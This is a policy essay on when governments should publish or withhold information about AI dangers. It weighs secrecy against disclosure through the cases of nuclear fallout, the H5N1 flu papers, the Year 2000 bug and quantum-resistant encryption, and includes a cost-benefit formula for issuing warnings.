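Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew how it worked. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this lesson to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a system's design can slow an attacker down, but argue that secrecy doesn't remove flaws, that it makes people who rely on it feel safer than they are, and that publishing mistakes helps other designers learn from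 them.

This reply works best when someone can fix the flaw. If people have already downloaded a dangerous model, no one can fix every copy, and publication helps only if potential victims can protect themselves. The hospitals in the example could do that, but people threatened by an engineered virus might have to wait months for a vaccine.

Bostrom did not conclude that governments should suppress dangerous information whenever they can. An enemy who discovers a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former MI5 officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom also noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought access to secrets was the main source of power for many insiders. Officials who cite an information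 hazard should therefore be able to explain what an attacker would gain from the information, how soon the attacker would probably find it anyway, and who could use the time before then.

### Companies' secrets and goodwill

An agency that uncovers a terrorist plot normally controls the evidence, subject to its allies' wishes, but much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to the developers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and thought some might never be released. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased system without the company's permission. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry.

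Where companies give access voluntarily, an agency that publishes an embarrassing result may get less time with the next model, or none. The agency may then have to stay silent about one danger to learn about several others. But the public cannot tell whether an official is withholding a result to preserve access or to protect a company, because the official behaves the same way in both cases.

Companies have less reason to carry out a threat to withdraw from government testing because they benefit from it too, including by gaining knowledge of real attackers that they cannot buy elsewhere. Stix and colleagues suggested that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for information about internal systems. The agency and the company can also agree before a test which results the agency will publish and when, so that the company does not see publication as hostile.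 Legislators could make access compulsory, which would remove the agency's fear of exclusion, but the company could still claim protection for its trade secrets. An agency can usually describe what a model can do without revealing those secrets. For example, it could report that a model broke into a hospital network without explaining how the developer trained it.

### Doubt and alarm

Early evidence is often weak, and an agency that warns too soon may have to retract the warning. AI tests can underestimate a model because somebody may later find a better way to prompt it, or overestimate it because a real network, unlike the test network, has people watching for intruders. But testers can publish how often a model succeeded and under what conditions. Uncertainty is a better reason to withhold a forecast, such as a prediction that AI will escape human control, because there are no repeated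 trials to report.

Officials also fear how the public and markets will react to a disclosure. If a regulator announced that AI had found a weakness in the software banks use for payments, a customer who thinks her bank is sound might still withdraw her money because she expects other customers to withdraw theirs. A finding about one leading AI model could move the share prices of its developer and many other companies. If the agency told a few companies first, people at those companies could trade on the news.

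The studies of public warnings discussed later address how often people panic. Even where the fear of panic is justified, silence helps only if the information stays secret. If it leaks, people hear about the danger without advice and learn that the government hid it. Agencies also have reason to choose their words carefully, because a lurid description may provoke reactions that dry prose would not, which Bostrom called an "evocation hazard". They can also delay an announcement until markets close, and tell people what to do.

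### Ways of disclosing part

The simplest form of partial disclosure is a conclusion without its evidence, such as "a model on sale in Britain can break into a typical hospital network". An agency can publish it within hours, but readers have to trust the agency. Publishing the conclusion is still better than saying nothing, because it lets a member of Parliament know what to ask about. David Pozen, an American legal scholar, distinguishes shallow secrets, which outsiders know exist, from deep ones, which they do not. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that people can hardly request information they have never heard of. Pozen proposed that governments disclose secret activities in general terms where they can.

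An agency can disclose more through a sanitised summary, which is a rewrite of the secret report without the details that would identify a source or help an attacker. American agencies mark some reports with a "tearline" and put a version for wider circulation below it. A good summary keeps the analysts' degree of confidence, the main reasons for it and any disagreement among them, since these rarely identify anyone.

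Delayed release suits secrets that become harmless over time. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains that American officials normally mark secret information for release after ten years if they cannot name an earlier date. A sensible date for disclosing a weakness in an AI model would depend on how long the weakness takes to fix.

An agency can instead notify only those who can fix the problem. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure when the finder of a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. Hall and colleagues contrast it with full disclosure, in which everyone, including attackers, learns of the flaw at the same time. When a government finds a software flaw, it uses the equities process to decide whether to tell the developer. Private notice protects people fastest, but voters learn nothing until the agency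 publishes.

The last method is to let cleared outsiders examine the evidence and report whether it supports the conclusion. Stix and colleagues proposed that companies, before using a system internally, give details of its capabilities, tests and safeguards to relevant government agencies and to staff with suitable clearance. Bommasani and colleagues favoured independent evaluators with legal protection. Reviewers add little if the agency chooses them, or if they may speak only when they agree. They should be free to publish a bare statement that they were not convinced.

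Partial disclosure is legally risky for American agencies because of the rule on official acknowledgement that came up in the Khashoggi case. In 2013 an appeals court held that the CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had an interest in drone strikes, after the President, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's own director had all spoken about them. But an ambiguous presidential tweet about payments to Syrian rebels did not oblige the CIA to admit that it had records. Vague statements are therefore safer than precise ones, and a cautious lawyer may advise an agency to say as little as possible.

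### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, as Congress considered authorising a war, the CIA published a white paper on Iraq's weapons. Most readers took it for a summary of what the intelligence agencies believed, but the classified National Intelligence Estimate of the same month was more carefully worded.

In the classified estimate on Iraq, analysts wrote, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* recounts that they dropped "we assess" from the public version and stated the production as fact. They did add "probably" to the list of agents. They also cut an admission that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile, according to an account published by Global Policy Forum. Inspectors found no such stockpile after the invasion.

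Congressional investigators examined the changes in 2004. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* records that work on the public paper began in May 2002, months before the classified estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, also points to a draft from July. The public paper therefore cannot have begun as a summary of the estimate, and Prados argues that it was part of a campaign for public support.

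None of the missing caveats would have exposed a source. The words "we assess" identify nobody, and admitting ignorance about a stockpile would have shown Iraq only that the Americans were guessing. Restoring the caveats would have made the public paper faithful to the classified one, but would not have made either correct. Kerr (2004) reported in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found the main judgments in the classified estimate overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports.

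Readers could not compare the two versions before the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group in Washington, lists an extract that the White House released in July 2003 and a fuller text that the CIA released in June 2004.

Britain's dossier of September 2002 had similar faults. It claimed that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order, without explaining that analysts thought this referred to battlefield munitions. The Butler Review concluded in July 2004 that the claim should not have appeared without that explanation. The review also said the dossier's failure to make clear the analysts' warnings about the limits of their intelligence was a serious weakness.

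### Ukraine in 2022

American and British officials disclosed some of their intelligence before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In early December 2021, US officials let the *Washington Post* report an intelligence assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022. In January they accused Russia of preparing a staged attack as a pretext for invading, and Britain named a politician it said Moscow was considering as Ukraine's leader. On 17 February Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that Russia would manufacture a pretext, then use missiles, bombs and cyber attacks before its tanks advanced on targets that included Kyiv. Russia attacked a week later, largely as he had described.

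The officials gave their conclusions but withheld most of the evidence. When a State Department spokesman announced on 3 February that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity, a reporter asked for proof and received none. The spokesman argued that the declassified statement was itself the evidence. The reporter's distrust was reasonable after the faulty intelligence on Iraq. But outsiders could check some of the officials' claims against commercial satellite photographs of Russian troops, and others would prove true or false within weeks.

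The record was good but imperfect. Britain's claim about the politician remains hard to verify, and many American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. The warnings did not stop the invasion, but they probably made it easier to organise sanctions and harder for Russia to blame Ukraine. The policy is also easy to judge too kindly because Russia did invade. Had Vladimir Putin changed his mind in mid-February, the announcements might now look like another intelligence failure like Iraq, even if they had been accurate when officials made them.

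The warnings also did harm, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky, who complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy. That August he told the *Washington Post* that warning Ukrainians plainly would have cost the country $7 billion a month from October 2021. Some Ukrainians replied that they would have moved their families or bought supplies if he had spoken more frankly.

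Claims about an AI model are like the troop photographs if outsiders can test the same model, so an agency has little excuse for asking people to take such claims on trust. Claims about what a hostile government means to do with AI are more like the claims about Putin's intentions. An agency may have to withhold the evidence for these, but it can still say how confident it is and describe what people should see if the claims are right.

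### When a warning is worth giving

A warning is worth giving if its expected benefit, p × e × L, is greater than C + h. Here p is the chance that the threat is real, L is the loss it would cause, and e is the share of that loss the warning would avert. C is the cost of the precautions people would take, and h is the harm from what attackers would learn.

Suppose a possible AI-enabled attack would cost £2 billion, and either a general or a detailed warning would prompt £20 million of precautions. The general warning would avert 30 per cent of the loss and do £5 million of harm by helping attackers. The detailed warning would avert 40 per cent but do £30 million of harm. If the threat has a 5 per cent chance of being real, the general warning averts an expected loss of £30 million at a cost of £25 million, a net gain of £5 million. The detailed warning averts an expected £40 million at a cost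 of £50 million, a net loss of £10 million.

The table shows how the result changes with p. The last column assumes the agency can send the detailed version privately to everyone who needs it, so attackers learn no more than they would from the general warning. The figures are all invented, and each is the expected gain or loss compared with silence.

| Chance the threat is real | General public warning | Detailed public warning | Detailed private notice |
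|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −£13m | −£34m | −£9m |
| 5% | +£5m | −£10m | +£15m |
| 15% | +£65m | +£70m | +£95m |

At 2 per cent, saying nothing is better than any kind of warning. A general warning becomes worthwhile at just over 4 per cent, and a detailed public warning is better than a general one only above 12.5 per cent. Private notice is the best option wherever any warning is justified, but only if the agency can find everyone at risk and none of them leaks it. If attackers already know everything in the detailed warning, h falls to zero, and at 5 per cent that warning gains £20 million, twice as much as the general one. Officials who cite an information hazard should therefore first check whether the information is already circulating among criminals.

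The formula looks more precise than its inputs are. Few analysts could say whether the chance of a new kind of attack is 3 per cent or 5 per cent, yet the decision to issue the general warning depends on the answer. The agency that estimates p may also want to stay silent or to frighten people. Officials should publish the range of estimates that would change their decision, or at least show it to an independent reviewer. They should also consider whether another week of testing would make the estimate of p more precise, because the formula only compares warning now with never warning.

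The formula's term h covers what attackers learn, but not the death of an informant, an ally's loss of trust or a company's refusal to share its next model. The formula also leaves out how a false alarm affects the next warning. It adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they fell on one person, although hospitals may pay for the precautions while patients bear the risk.

The formula produces its strangest results for very large dangers. If L is £2 trillion and the other figures for the general warning stay the same, a threat with a one in 20,000 chance justifies the warning. But if nobody can take any useful precaution, e is zero and the formula never justifies a warning, however great the loss. It leaves out what voters and legislators might do with the information, which was the point of the self-government argument.

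## How governments warned about earlier technologies

American officials have had to decide whether to warn the public about nuclear weapons, laboratory-made flu viruses, the Year 2000 computer bug and future quantum computers. They knew different things in each case and had different reasons to keep quiet. Historians can now compare what officials knew with what they said, and ask whether the public could have used the information.

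### Nuclear weapons and fallout

Physicists themselves began the secrecy about nuclear weapons. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how, in 1940, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues started to withhold papers that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. One paper reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. The case for withholding the graphite paper was about as strong as such a case can be, because the paper would have helped an enemy and nobody could have used it for protection.

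By 1945 the US Army controlled information about the atomic bomb. On 11 June, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent a report to the Secretary of War. They argued that the United States could keep its lead for only a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of observers from other countries. They also doubted that Americans would approve of their country being the first to use the bomb if they knew what it could do. The report was secret, so the public could not respond to it. The government's scientific advisers concluded within a week that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the Franck report in 1946.

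On 12 August 1945, three days after the Nagasaki bomb, the Army released an official history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. His preface made the self-government argument for disclosure, that citizens could decide nuclear policy wisely only if they were informed. The Army also wanted the history to show the project's scientists what they could discuss. One of the rules it had agreed with Smyth allowed him to include a fact if about fifteen competent scientists could discover it in a college laboratory within a year. He therefore explained the physics and said much less about the engineering.

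A Moscow publisher brought out a Russian translation of the Smyth Report within months, and critics complained that Smyth had told the Soviet Union which methods worked, though Soviet spies inside the project had already sent more detail than he gave. The report also gave Americans some understanding of atomic energy as they argued about who should control it. In 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The same law made most information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, so the Commission, which was itself creating the danger, became almost the only source of official facts about it.

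On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts its force at 15 megatons; planners had expected 6. The fireball sucked up pulverised coral, which fell as radioactive ash on inhabited islands. Officials evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. The people of Rongelap, about 110 miles away, waited two days for evacuation. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency describes Bravo as the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilians.

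The US Atomic Energy Commission called the 1954 Bravo test a "routine atomic test", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. That description might have lasted longer if a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, had not returned to port on 14 March with 23 irradiated crewmen. They had been fishing 14 miles outside the danger area, which the US Navy had drawn to keep spies away, not to protect health. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wrongly claimed that they had been inside it. For security reasons, American specialists would not tell the crew's doctors what the fallout contained. One crewman died in September, and in January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests. The National Security Archive notes that Marshall Islanders exposed to the fallout received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

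By December 1954 the Commission had prepared a public statement on fallout. Strauss (1954) told President Eisenhower that leaks were causing alarm and that the best response was to state the facts frankly. But the Secretary of State wanted to wait until NATO negotiations were over, and Strauss had agreed. The Commission released the statement on 15 February 1955. By then, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955), the physicist Ralph Lapp had published his own estimate from unclassified information. He calculated that one bomb could contaminate about 10,000 square miles; Strauss's figure for Bravo was about 7,000. A Soviet physicist could have made the same calculation, so the delay kept little from an enemy, but it left Americans waiting two months for official advice on how to survive fallout.

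Strauss (1955), in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, explained that Bravo's fallout would have threatened the lives of nearly everyone in a belt reaching 140 miles downwind if they had stayed outdoors for 36 hours and taken no precautions. The ground floor of a wooden house would halve the radiation, a basement would cut it to a tenth, and a cellar under three feet of earth would cut it to one part in 5,000. Strauss told the public what the danger was, was honest about his assumptions and gave useful advice on protection. Many people still found the warning more frightening than comforting, and the *New York Times* wrote that the Commission's reassurances did not reassure.

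The Atomic Energy Commission was much less frank about its smaller tests in Nevada, where fallout landed on American towns. *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955), its booklet for people living nearby, said that 31 explosions had hurt nobody outside the site. It did include some useful precautions, saying that people under a fallout cloud might have to stay indoors for a few hours, as residents of St George, Utah, had already done once, or wash their hair and shake the dust off their shoes. But its general advice was, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out."

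Utah ranchers lost thousands of sheep after the 1953 nuclear tests, and the Atomic Energy Commission denied that radiation was responsible. A judge accepted the government's case in 1956. In 1982 the same judge concluded that officials had deceived him, but an appeals court overturned that finding.

The greater danger to people was in milk. Cows ate grass contaminated with iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid gland, and children drank the milk. In his February statement, Strauss said that the average American had received only a few per cent of a harmless dose of radioactive iodine from the previous spring's tests. He did not mention milk or children in that passage, and some children received much larger doses than the average suggested. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so families could have protected their children cheaply by using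 powdered milk for a few weeks or feeding their cows stored hay.

In a law enacted in January 1983, Congress ordered a study of the doses of radioactive iodine people received from fallout. The director of the National Cancer Institute presented the finished report to senators more than fourteen years later (Klausner, 1997). The institute's *Educational Materials on Radioactive Iodine (I-131) from Fallout* gives an estimate of 11,300 to 212,000 thyroid cancers. The range is wide because nobody had measured most people's doses. By then a warning could do little for those people's health. An expert panel found no evidence that screening would help them live longer, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Panel rejects screening for thyroid cancer*. The report still mattered for accountability, but it came more than forty years too late for people to change what they drank.

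Strauss may have believed his own reassurances. *Dangers from Tests* (The Press, 1955) shows that in April 1955 he attacked "reckless and alarming" predictions about the tests. But officials also judged information by its effect on public opinion. *Release of Redwing Statements* (Strauss, 1956) records a discussion about announcing that new weapons produced less fallout. At a meeting the week before, officials had complained of the "almost disastrous effects" of releasing a general's testimony about nuclear war with the Soviet Union. An agency that readily publishes good news but regrets releasing bad news will mislead people even if all its statements are true.

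The people downwind of the Nevada tests lost in *Allen v. United States*, but Congress created a fund for them in 1990. The fund stopped taking claims after June 2024, according to a guide for claimants, *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. The Justice Department says a law of 4 July 2025 revived it. The journalist Silversmith reported that the payment to downwinders had doubled to $100,000 and that claims would close at the end of 2027. The Office of Rep. Moylan (2026), Guam's delegate to Congress, objects in a bill summary that the fund still excludes some exposed communities.

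### The flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to predict how flu behaves in people. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Fouchier described his results at a conference that September, so the government could not have kept the discovery secret, but it could still try to limit how much of the method was published.

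The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the two papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit details that would let others make the virus. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that scientists had not known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals. The board wanted to warn health officials everywhere that it could, without giving attackers the instructions.

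The board's advice had no legal force. But NIH agreed with it, and *Science* and *Nature* delayed the papers, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* noted that under the original plan, only selected scientists would have received the full versions. The plan depended on a secure way to choose those scientists and send them the details, and none existed. The board later said that one was critically needed and that many of the obstacles were legal.

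The researchers presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, and both teams then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned the researchers and heard a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarification.

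The majority reasoned that an attacker could not directly use the information in the revised papers, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also cited new evidence from the field suggesting that knowing the mutations might help officials spot dangerous strains and choose vaccines. And they feared that other countries would share less if the United States appeared to withhold information that could save lives. Kawaoka thought that a better understanding of the benefits had changed members' minds. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he said his team had been able to explain how few mutations some circulating viruses still needed to spread through the air.

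The six dissenters read the same manuscript and reached the opposite conclusion. They thought Fouchier's altered viruses appeared to be airborne and about as dangerous as the original strain, and that the paper would help someone misuse them soon. They also doubted the benefits of publishing, because viruses in nature might evolve differently, officials who concentrated on the published mutations might miss others, and the surveillance system could not detect a highly transmissible strain in time to stop it. Both sides accepted that information can be too dangerous to publish, but they disagreed about whether this information was. The public could not judge, because the decisive details were the ones whose publication was in dispute.

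Health authorities could use the papers to look for the mutations and review their vaccine stocks, and governments could use them to decide whether to fund more such work, but ordinary people could do nothing with them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody is known to have used either paper to make a weapon, but this is weak evidence that the majority was right, because few people with the necessary skills have ever wanted to make one.

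The affair affected experiments more than publication. The day before the board announced its decision, the government introduced a policy for reviewing risky research it funded. The board urged officials to identify dangers before the work began. The government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014, resumed in 2017 and ordered another pause in May 2025. By the time a paper reaches a journal, several people already know how to repeat the experiment, so officials can only slow the spread of that knowledge.

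### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. In 2000, a program that calculated ages by subtraction could therefore give the age of someone born in 1970 as minus 70. Discovering this problem required no intelligence sources. The programmer Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971, but most managers assumed they would replace their systems long before 2000.

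The US Social Security Administration began its Year 2000 computer repairs in 1989, but most of the federal government started much later. In July 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged President Bill Clinton to put someone in charge of the work. In February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion under John Koskinen. Representative Stephen Horn gave federal departments letter grades for their progress, and many of the early grades were poor.

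The council's main difficulty was that thousands of organisations each held a small part of the information. A bank could test its own computers but also needed to know whether its telephone and electricity companies' systems would work. Those companies' lawyers often advised them to say nothing, because a customer might sue if a reassuring statement turned out to be wrong.

In October 1998, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act to reduce the legal risk of sharing information about year 2000 computer problems. If a firm labelled a statement as a readiness disclosure, a plaintiff generally could not use it in court to prove the firm's liability. The act also protected firms that were honestly mistaken about their readiness. Competitors could exchange repairs without breaking competition law, and the government could collect information through special requests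 without having to release it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act did not excuse firms whose systems then failed.

The council worked with trade associations and published regular summaries of how ready each industry was. Koskinen advised households to prepare as they would for a winter storm, with a few days' food and water. This advice was modest and inexpensive to follow, although some commentators expected the threat to end civilisation. The Federal Reserve arranged for an extra $50 billion in banknotes in case people withdrew their savings.

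In late 1999 the Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem between 1995 and 2001, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates started at around $300 billion. When 2000 began, the power stayed on, but the Pentagon could not process information from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received a wrong assessment of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the fault until May.

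Koskinen and others credited the repairs with limiting the damage. Sceptics replied that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less without suffering much more, and that many American schools and small firms had done almost nothing and fared just as well. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the effort had been wasteful, and that organisations could have fixed many minor systems only after they failed. Consultants had made a lot of money from the work, and officials did not risk their jobs by being too careful.

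The comparison between countries is weaker evidence against the warning than it looks. Russia relied less on computers, and late starters everywhere benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for customers in the United States and Britain. A school that survived without preparing also proves little, because schools, unlike banks, can keep paper records for a week. But the sceptics are probably right that governments encouraged organisations to treat every system as urgent. Programmers found and corrected many real date faults in large financial systems, so most likely the warning was sound but some money was wasted. Nobody can say how much, because no country with comparable systems left them uncorrected.

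### Preparing for quantum computers

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems that the most widely used forms of public-key encryption rely on. These methods let strangers exchange secrets over the internet and check who sent a message. No quantum computer that large existed, and for two decades most organisations ignored the risk.

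In August 2015, the NSA announced on its website that it would soon begin moving to encryption that could resist quantum computers. For years it had urged government suppliers to adopt elliptic-curve encryption. It now advised those who had not yet done so to avoid spending heavily on that change and to prepare for quantum-resistant encryption instead. It offered no evidence that a quantum computer was close, and a few months later it said it did not know when, or whether, one capable of breaking encryption would exist.

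It can be sensible to warn about a quantum computer that breaks current encryption even though one may never exist. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test that uses three numbers, where *x* is how many years the information must stay secret, *y* is how many years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* is how many years it will be until someone has such a computer. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them later. Suppose medical records must stay private for 10 years, replacement takes 8, and the computer arrives in 15. Records sent in the last three years before the replacement is complete will then be readable while they should still be secret. To give useful advice in this case, an official only needs to know whether *z* is likely to be less than 18.

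The announcement nevertheless puzzled experts. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, an October 2015 essay, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes asked why the agency had turned away from elliptic curves, which Koblitz had helped to introduce to cryptography. They considered several explanations. The agency might have made a secret advance in quantum computing, or found a weakness in elliptic curves that it did not want to reveal. It might have wanted people to adopt new methods it already knew how to break, or hoped that Russia and China would waste money following its lead. It might also simply have been planning for government systems that stay in use for decades. They could not establish which was right.

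Their suspicion was reasonable. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness into a published standard for generating random numbers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had issued the standard, told people to stop using it. Because the NSA's job included both breaking and protecting encryption, an outsider could not tell which of the two the 2015 announcement was meant to serve.

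The United States avoided this problem by letting outsiders test the remedy. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose new methods and to attack one another's. It received 82 proposals and accepted 69 for the first round. In 2022 one researcher broke a finalist called Rainbow over a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke a promising method called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Both failures happened before anyone had to rely on the methods. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024.

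Some experts remained unconvinced, and in 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued for records of the NSA's part in the process. In the 1990s, as Mark and Scher describe, he had challenged the government's restrictions on publishing an encryption program, and a district court had ruled that the source code was protected speech.

Governments then set deadlines for replacing the old methods. In May 2022 President Joe Biden set 2035 as the target for removing most of the risk from federal systems. The NSA decided that new equipment for national security systems should normally use the new methods from 1 January 2027. In 2024 NIST proposed phasing out common versions of the old methods after 2030 and banning them after 2035. Britain's NCSC adopted a similar timetable. The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break the old methods also fell. In 2019 the Google researcher Craig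 Gidney and a colleague calculated that breaking a standard key would take 20 million quantum bits, the basic units of such a computer. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than one million, still far more than anyone had built.

Ordinary people have had little to do beyond updating their devices. By October 2025, the new encryption protected more than half of the human web traffic handled by Cloudflare, a large network company. Hospitals with old equipment and governments with long-lived secrets have more work ahead.

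The joint statement of 2 December 2026 on AI companies' discoveries came less than a month before the NSA's deadline for new equipment. The discoveries gave officials a second reason to hurry, but outsiders could check less of the evidence than in 2015, when anyone could read Shor's proof and see which cryptographic methods were in danger.

### Knowledge, remedies and trust

| Case | Who held the knowledge | Remedy when officials spoke | Trust in the warning |
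|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fallout | The Commission held most of the measurements | Shelter, washing and, for iodine, uncontaminated milk | Low after Bravo, especially in Japan |
| H5N1 papers | Two laboratories, their colleagues and the reviewers | Surveillance and vaccines, both slow | Experts split over the danger |
| Year 2000 | Thousands of firms and agencies, each with a part | Programmers could repair the code | Fairly high before the date, lower afterwards |
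| Quantum computing | Shor's proof was public, and the NSA's own estimates were secret | None ready in 2015, published standards from 2024 | Low at first, higher for the openly tested remedy |

Secrecy worked best when only a few people knew and they agreed to keep quiet, as the physicists did in 1940. It worked badly once outsiders had part of the story. The *Lucky Dragon* brought evidence of Bravo into a Japanese harbour, Lapp worked out the scale of the fallout without official data, and Fouchier had told a conference about his virus before the board met. In all three cases, officials could no longer keep people from hearing of the danger and could decide only whether the government would also give them an accurate account.

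Warnings were more useful when they included a remedy, but officials did not always offer the one people needed. The Atomic Energy Commission told Americans how to survive a Soviet attack, which never came. Most of its advice on fallout was correct, but it did not tell people to change their milk during nuclear tests. Concern about blame may help explain the omission. By warning about milk, the Commission would have admitted that it was causing the danger itself, whereas the Soviet Union would have been to blame for an attack.

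Conflicts of this kind also explain much of the distrust in the other cases. Part of the NSA's job is to break encryption, consultants earned fees from the year 2000 problem, and the flu researchers wanted to publish their work. These interests did not make any of them wrong, and Shor's proof holds whatever the NSA wants. But people could judge a claim separately from the interest behind it only when someone independent could check it, which is why NIST's competition did more for confidence than further NSA statements could have. The H5N1 board was independent enough to disagree in public and publish its vote, though readers still could not see all the evidence it relied on. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and made a separate body responsible for regulating nuclear safety.

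The year 2000 case suggests that a successful warning can also damage trust. If people act on it and nothing happens, they may decide that the danger was never real. Officials can partly guard against this by keeping records of the faults they find and repair, which are better evidence of the danger than the absence of failures.

### How far the comparisons with AI hold

Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent for an agency that must report on the dangers of a technology its government wants. A ministry that both promotes AI investment and runs the body that tests AI models has a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict. Officials could also borrow a rule from the Smyth report and, before withholding a finding about a model, ask whether a small, competent team could reproduce it within a few weeks. If so, secrecy would delay defenders about as much as attackers.

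The comparison fails because the Commission controlled the bombs, the test sites and most of the data, whereas private companies build the leading AI models and outsiders can test the ones on sale. Mark and Scher suggest that the law on nuclear secrets could serve as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They concede that American courts would presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Such a law would also bring back the weakness of the 1950s, because the agency that classified the research could become the only one able to say how dangerous it was.

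The H5N1 dispute resembles a decision about publishing an AI test result. Both involve an information hazard, and experts may disagree about how much a finding adds to what attackers already have. The board's plan for restricted access failed, and an AI institute that intends to give full details only to hospitals or trusted researchers could fail in the same way unless it has a secure system and a legal basis for doing so before it finds a dangerous result.

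Few readers of a flu paper, however, have the laboratory, the virus and the skill to use it. An AI model can supply much of the skill, and a criminal may need only an account. The board also took about four months to reverse its first recommendation. In that time, millions of people might start using a model that an AI institute had tested, or the developer might replace it. An AI review therefore needs a much shorter deadline, and probably a provisional warning while it continues.

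AI resembles the year 2000 problem in that many firms each hold part of the information and fear the consequences of revealing it. The 1998 law on year 2000 disclosures is a good model for AI incident reports, especially because it protected honest statements without excusing the failures they described. Any confidentiality for these reports would need an end date, which California's AI incident reporting rules lack.

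In most other respects AI is the harder problem. The Y2K date fault had a known cause, a fixed deadline and no intelligent opponent, and publishing its details could not make it worse. Programmers could search code for it line by line, but AI developers cannot yet inspect a model that way to confirm that it will never deceive them or help an attacker. There is also no date after which everyone will agree that the danger from AI has passed, so an official who warns about it may have to defend the warning for years while the threat is neither realized nor ruled out.

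Quantum computing is the better comparison for forecasts. The NSA warned about a quantum computer that did not yet exist, gave no date for its arrival, and was right that preparation would take longer than most organisations expected. Mosca's reasoning also applies to AI when precautions take a long time. If hospitals need five years to replace vulnerable equipment and AI-enabled attacks may become common in three, hospitals should start now, even if the three-year estimate is uncertain.

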